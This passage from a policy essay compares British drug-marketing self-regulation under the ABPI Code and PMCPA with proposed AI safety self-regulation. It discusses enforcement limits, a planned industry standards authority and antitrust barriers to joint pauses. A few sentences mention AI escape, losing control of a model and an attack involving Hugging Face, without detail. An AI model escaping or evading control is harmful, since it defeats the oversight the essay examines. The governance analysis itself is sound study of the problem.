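An adjudicator would also need access to internal documents. The PMCPA needed a leaked briefing and an audit to learn the truth about Astellas's Milan meeting. California Attorney General Bonta can issue subpoenas, and his office served one on OpenAI in September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He complains that he got little back except public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Researchers and campaigners, who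 can't issue subpoenas, can expect to see even less.

SB 53 is supposed to help with this. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. They think California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Until it does, companies will still mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept their promises.

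## Where the comparison between drug marketing and AI safety holds and where it fails

Nobody has yet ruled on whether an AI company kept its safety promises, so anyone studying how well companies keep such promises has to look at other industries. Drug marketing offers a long record, but several of its differences from AI make an AI code harder to enforce than the ABPI Code, and a few make it easier.

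### What others have borrowed from other industries

Most writers on AI compare it with something more dangerous than advertising. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, found that nuclear models seem to dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on the nuclear, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity fields to argue that openness helps those who oversee a responsible developer and also reduces the developer's legal exposure.

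The AI companies are modelling their planned standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the finance industry's own body for policing American brokers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with rivals on the project, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes plans to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises. The planners hadn't settled who could join or whether the Authority would test models itself.

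American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. The planned Authority lacks both advantages. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. BBB National Programs' *Industry Self-Regulation* is more hopeful, on the grounds that companies can adapt what worked elsewhere and draw on their own experience. The organisation runs self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in the answer.

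*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical trials and civil aviation as models but calls both imperfect. AI capabilities change so quickly that what a pre-release check needs to cover keeps changing, and people disagree more about what a test of an AI model should measure than about what a drug trial should measure. Both differences also weaken the comparison with drug advertising, where an adjudicator can usually check a leaflet's claim against a published trial.

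### What outsiders can see and judge

An advertisement has to reach doctors to work, so a company can't hide it from everyone. But an AI company can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders learn that it exists. A system that relies on complaints will therefore miss more breaches in AI than in drug marketing.

However, the worst drug cases also involved hidden conduct rather than visible advertisements. Astellas chose its guests for Milan in private, and the reason came out only through a leaked briefing. AI companies' work also leaves better records than a sales representative's chat with a doctor, because training runs, test results and the actions of AI agents can all be logged. Inspection could therefore be more useful in AI than in drug marketing, even though secrecy weakens complaints, if companies keep those logs and give inspectors access.

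Companies can't easily fill the gap by vouching for themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on ways of governing AI models while they are running, considers an industry that regulates itself through reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. Several technical methods of proving a company's actions fail in that setting because the proof means little without a trusted third party to verify it. The paper leaves open the possibility that companies could solve this by setting up accredited laboratories or independent auditors.

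Outsiders also find it harder to recognise a breach of an AI safety code. A doctor or a rival drug company can check a leaflet against the evidence. Few people outside the AI companies can tell whether a test for bioweapons knowledge was adequate, and the rivals who could tell usually have not seen the details.

This difference is smaller than it appears. Doctors were poor watchdogs in practice, since only one of about 100 guests in Milan seems to have complained. Many AI promises also take no expertise to check. For example, anyone can see that a safety framework is six months late. But the central question, whether a model is too dangerous to release, does need experts. A complaints body for AI could probably deal with skipped steps and missing documents, but it would struggle with bad judgement, which could do much more harm.

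### Rules that are still changing

The ABPI Code partly restates medicines law, and the PMCPA can draw on decades of rulings. AI companies are still writing their standards, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of OpenAI's own framework. An adjudicator of AI safety codes would have less law and precedent to rely on, so companies could more easily dispute what a code requires.

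But the British drug industry also started without settled rules. The ABPI agreed its Code in 1958, ten years before the Medicines Act 1968 created a modern system of drug regulation. The clause against bringing "discredit" on the industry is still vague, and the PMCPA gives it meaning case by case. We should expect some poor early rulings while standards are unsettled, but that doesn't justify having no rulings. A code can also add more where there is little law, because it may restrain conduct that would otherwise be legal.

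The speed at which safety codes change is a bigger problem than their vagueness. Anthropic now revises its safety policy so often that a ruling on one version may be little help in interpreting the next.

### Licences and a state buyer

A drug company needs a state licence to sell a medicine in Britain, and the NHS is by far its most important customer. Most AI companies can release a model without a licence and sell it to millions of private customers. So drug companies should have more to fear from the state than AI companies do, and a code that fails to restrain drug companies should be even less likely to restrain AI companies.

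The case histories weaken this argument, because the British state hardly used its leverage over Astellas or Novo Nordisk. Dependence on the state may explain why nearly every drug company accepts the ABPI Code, but there is less evidence that it makes them follow the Code. AI companies depend less on the state than drug companies do, but it is not clear that they are less exposed to it, since the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 without any licensing law.

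### A handful of companies

The PMCPA's Appeal Board can draw its industry members from dozens of companies, but only three companies are planning the AI Authority. If one of them were accused, the other two founders would be among its closest rivals. They would gain from a harsh ruling, but might prefer a mild one in case they were accused next. In Greece, Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly settled by withdrawing their complaints against each other, and a small group of AI companies could easily do the same. An independent majority would stop rivals from controlling the verdict, but it wouldn't make them file complaints.

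A single company that breaks the rules can also do more damage in AI than in drug marketing. If nine drug companies in ten advertise honestly, doctors still get mostly honest advertisements, but some AI risks depend on the least careful company. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. If several American companies have similar models and all but one restrict access, Chinese developers can still copy the abilities of the unrestricted model.

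Suppose there are five AI companies, and each has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to restrict access. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For that chance to exceed 95%, each company would have to be about 99% reliable. A compliance record that would be excellent in drug marketing could still leave a serious risk in AI.

The ABPI Code covers nearly the whole British market, but an AI safety code that binds only American companies would leave out their foreign competitors. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified in 2026 that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six. Such a code might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months.

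Having few companies does help self-regulation, because the enforcer has fewer to watch and free riding is less tempting. The American nuclear industry's inspection body also had few members, but they barely competed with each other, whereas AI companies compete fiercely.

### When a ruling comes too late

The PMCPA can make a company withdraw a misleading leaflet and write to the doctors who received it. This limits the damage, though it doesn't help patients the leaflet has already harmed. But nobody can recall a model's weights once someone has stolen or published them, and a frontier safety framework is meant to prevent harms as severe as a biological attack.

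A system that takes a year to rule is poorly suited to AI. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks they can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double three times in a year, so by the date of the ruling the newest models could complete tasks eight times as long as the model in the complaint could.

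Irreversible harm also makes penalties a weaker deterrent. In Becker's model, a large enough penalty can deter any breach, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a release carries a small risk of harm far greater than the company's value, even the threat of bankruptcy won't make the company account for the whole risk.

Later rulings still have some use. Most breaches of a safety framework would be things like a late report or a shortened test, and punishing those could stop a company from becoming careless before anything terrible happens. Companies can also withdraw a model quickly while it runs only on their own servers, as Anthropic did in June. But for the decision to release a model, the better precedent in British drug regulation is the MHRA's vetting of launch advertisements before doctors see them.

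### Advantages that AI codes have

Drug company insiders mostly complained anonymously or after losing their jobs, whereas AI staff are more willing to speak under their own names. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July 2026 senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This openness helps the public understand the risks, but employees can warn that the whole industry is moving too fast without reporting a breach by their own employer, such as a skipped test.

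AI also has more independent evaluators. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute measure what models can do, and outsiders can compare their results with the companies' claims. The *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin* showed the value of independent evaluation when it challenged the advertising for Yasmin months before the state regulator changed its mind. But a medical journal can criticise an advertisement without the company's permission, while an evaluator usually needs permission to test an unreleased model. Evaluators may also become less independent. The Authority's planners have discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, although 李 notes that they hadn't yet approached everyone on their list.

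Press attention should help too. The PMCPA relies on publicity as its main sanction, but its ordinary rulings rarely get beyond the trade press, while the attack on Hugging Face made news around the world. But the press is better at covering a dramatic escape than a quietly weakened test, and bad publicity didn't stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares.

Securities law gives AI companies another reason to be honest. Since its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic has risked lawsuits if it misleads investors about something important to its business. Abbott, Roche, Astellas and Novo Nordisk were also listed companies, and they still broke the drug industry's code. But a trip to a Manchester greyhound track made no difference to the value of a multinational drug company, whereas losing control of a model could matter a great deal to an AI company's shareholders. However, the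 law requires honesty, not caution, so a company's lawyers may respond by making its safety promises vaguer.

Governments also take a much closer interest in frontier AI than in drug leaflets, but their interest isn't steady. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). According to 李, the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. In September President Trump rejected calls for regulation. The companies went on planning their Authority, though they should have lost interest at that point if they write codes only to keep legislation away. They may have continued because of the Hugging Face attack or because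 they expected a later government to be stricter.

### Does competition law stop AI companies from policing each other?

When the ABPI punishes a company for a misleading leaflet, it usually stops something the law already forbids. But AI companies that agree to hold back their models are agreeing to sell less, which is one of the main things competition law exists to prevent.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains the problem under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them, and a joint pause in AI development could look like such an agreement.

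Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, high if the companies sign a formal agreement, and in between if each makes a separate contract with the same auditor.

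A pause is more likely to hold if a code requires companies to notify each other, check compliance reliably and punish defectors with rising penalties. But these requirements could also become evidence against the companies, because they help a court to establish that the companies made an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence to a US antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

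The first such lawsuit followed an essay, published on 12 September 2026, in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that this amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The case may well fail, because public replies to an essay are weak evidence of a binding deal, but it will hardly encourage companies to go further.

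Fear of antitrust law already limits what Forum members discuss. Meserole testified that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of it. In July 2026 senators and representatives from both parties introduced a bill to protect cooperation on certain serious AI risks, including joint delays. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any delay and prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. Just Security's analysis supports the bill, but it was written by people who had helped to develop the proposal. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, though this doesn't mean that the exemption became law.

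Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted government guidance on what companies may do together. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. That is a fair worry about a body founded by three market leaders, particularly if it writes tests that smaller rivals can't afford.

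But competition law probably leaves room for most of what the PMCPA does. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more freedom to work together on safety than the debate suggests. They can develop common tests, hire auditors and publish findings without agreeing to sell less. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

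A single company could also let an independent panel rule on whether it had followed its own framework. That would require no agreement with a rival, and even the subscribers who sued don't object to companies slowing down individually. So competition law helps explain why AI companies haven't agreed to pause together, but not why each still judges whether it has kept its own promises.

The law would be a bigger obstacle to sanctions that keep a rival's model off the market. Expelling a company could have that effect if customers began to insist on membership. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require a pause when a model crosses a set threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. But the state would then be making the most important decision, leaving less to the industry's code.

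### Which drug findings carry over

Some of the drug-marketing findings are about how companies and enforcers behave in general, and these apply well to AI. Others depend on conditions that AI lacks, such as a self-regulatory body with many members or harm that a company can correct later.

| Finding from the drug record and related studies | Does it transfer to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Counting breaches doesn't measure compliance | Yes | Outsiders don't know how many tests and releases there were |
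| Insiders expose the worst hidden misconduct | Yes | Even more of the evidence stays inside AI companies |
| Small penalties don't deter large companies by themselves | Yes | The gain from an early release can dwarf a fixed fine |
| Certifying a company's procedures may not improve its results | Yes | Safety frameworks also consist largely of procedures |
| Enforcers that collect material find more breaches | With changes | They would need test results and internal logs, and experts to read them |
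| Audits with consequences can improve a company | With changes | They would have to happen before the next risky release |
| Publicity is the main sanction | With changes | The press pays more attention, but has no rulings to report |
| State powers deter little if companies don't expect their use | With changes | The US government does act, but not to enforce safety frameworks |
| Adjudicators rule against the companies that fund them | No | The PMCPA has many members, an independent majority on appeals and established rules |
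| Nearly every company accepts the code | No | Chinese developers and some American ones may stay out |
| A promise to stop usually ends the specific breach | No | The harm may already be irreversible |
| More than half of decided cases involve a breach | No | The figure depends on who complains and how the PMCPA screens complaints |

The comparison is least certain for adjudicators. The PMCPA's willingness to rule against the companies that fund it is the best part of its record, and nothing about it is unique to medicines. An AI body with an independent majority, secure funding and a duty to publish its rulings might do the same. But the PMCPA's record is not evidence that a body would do so if three rival companies chose its adjudicators and could reject its decisions.
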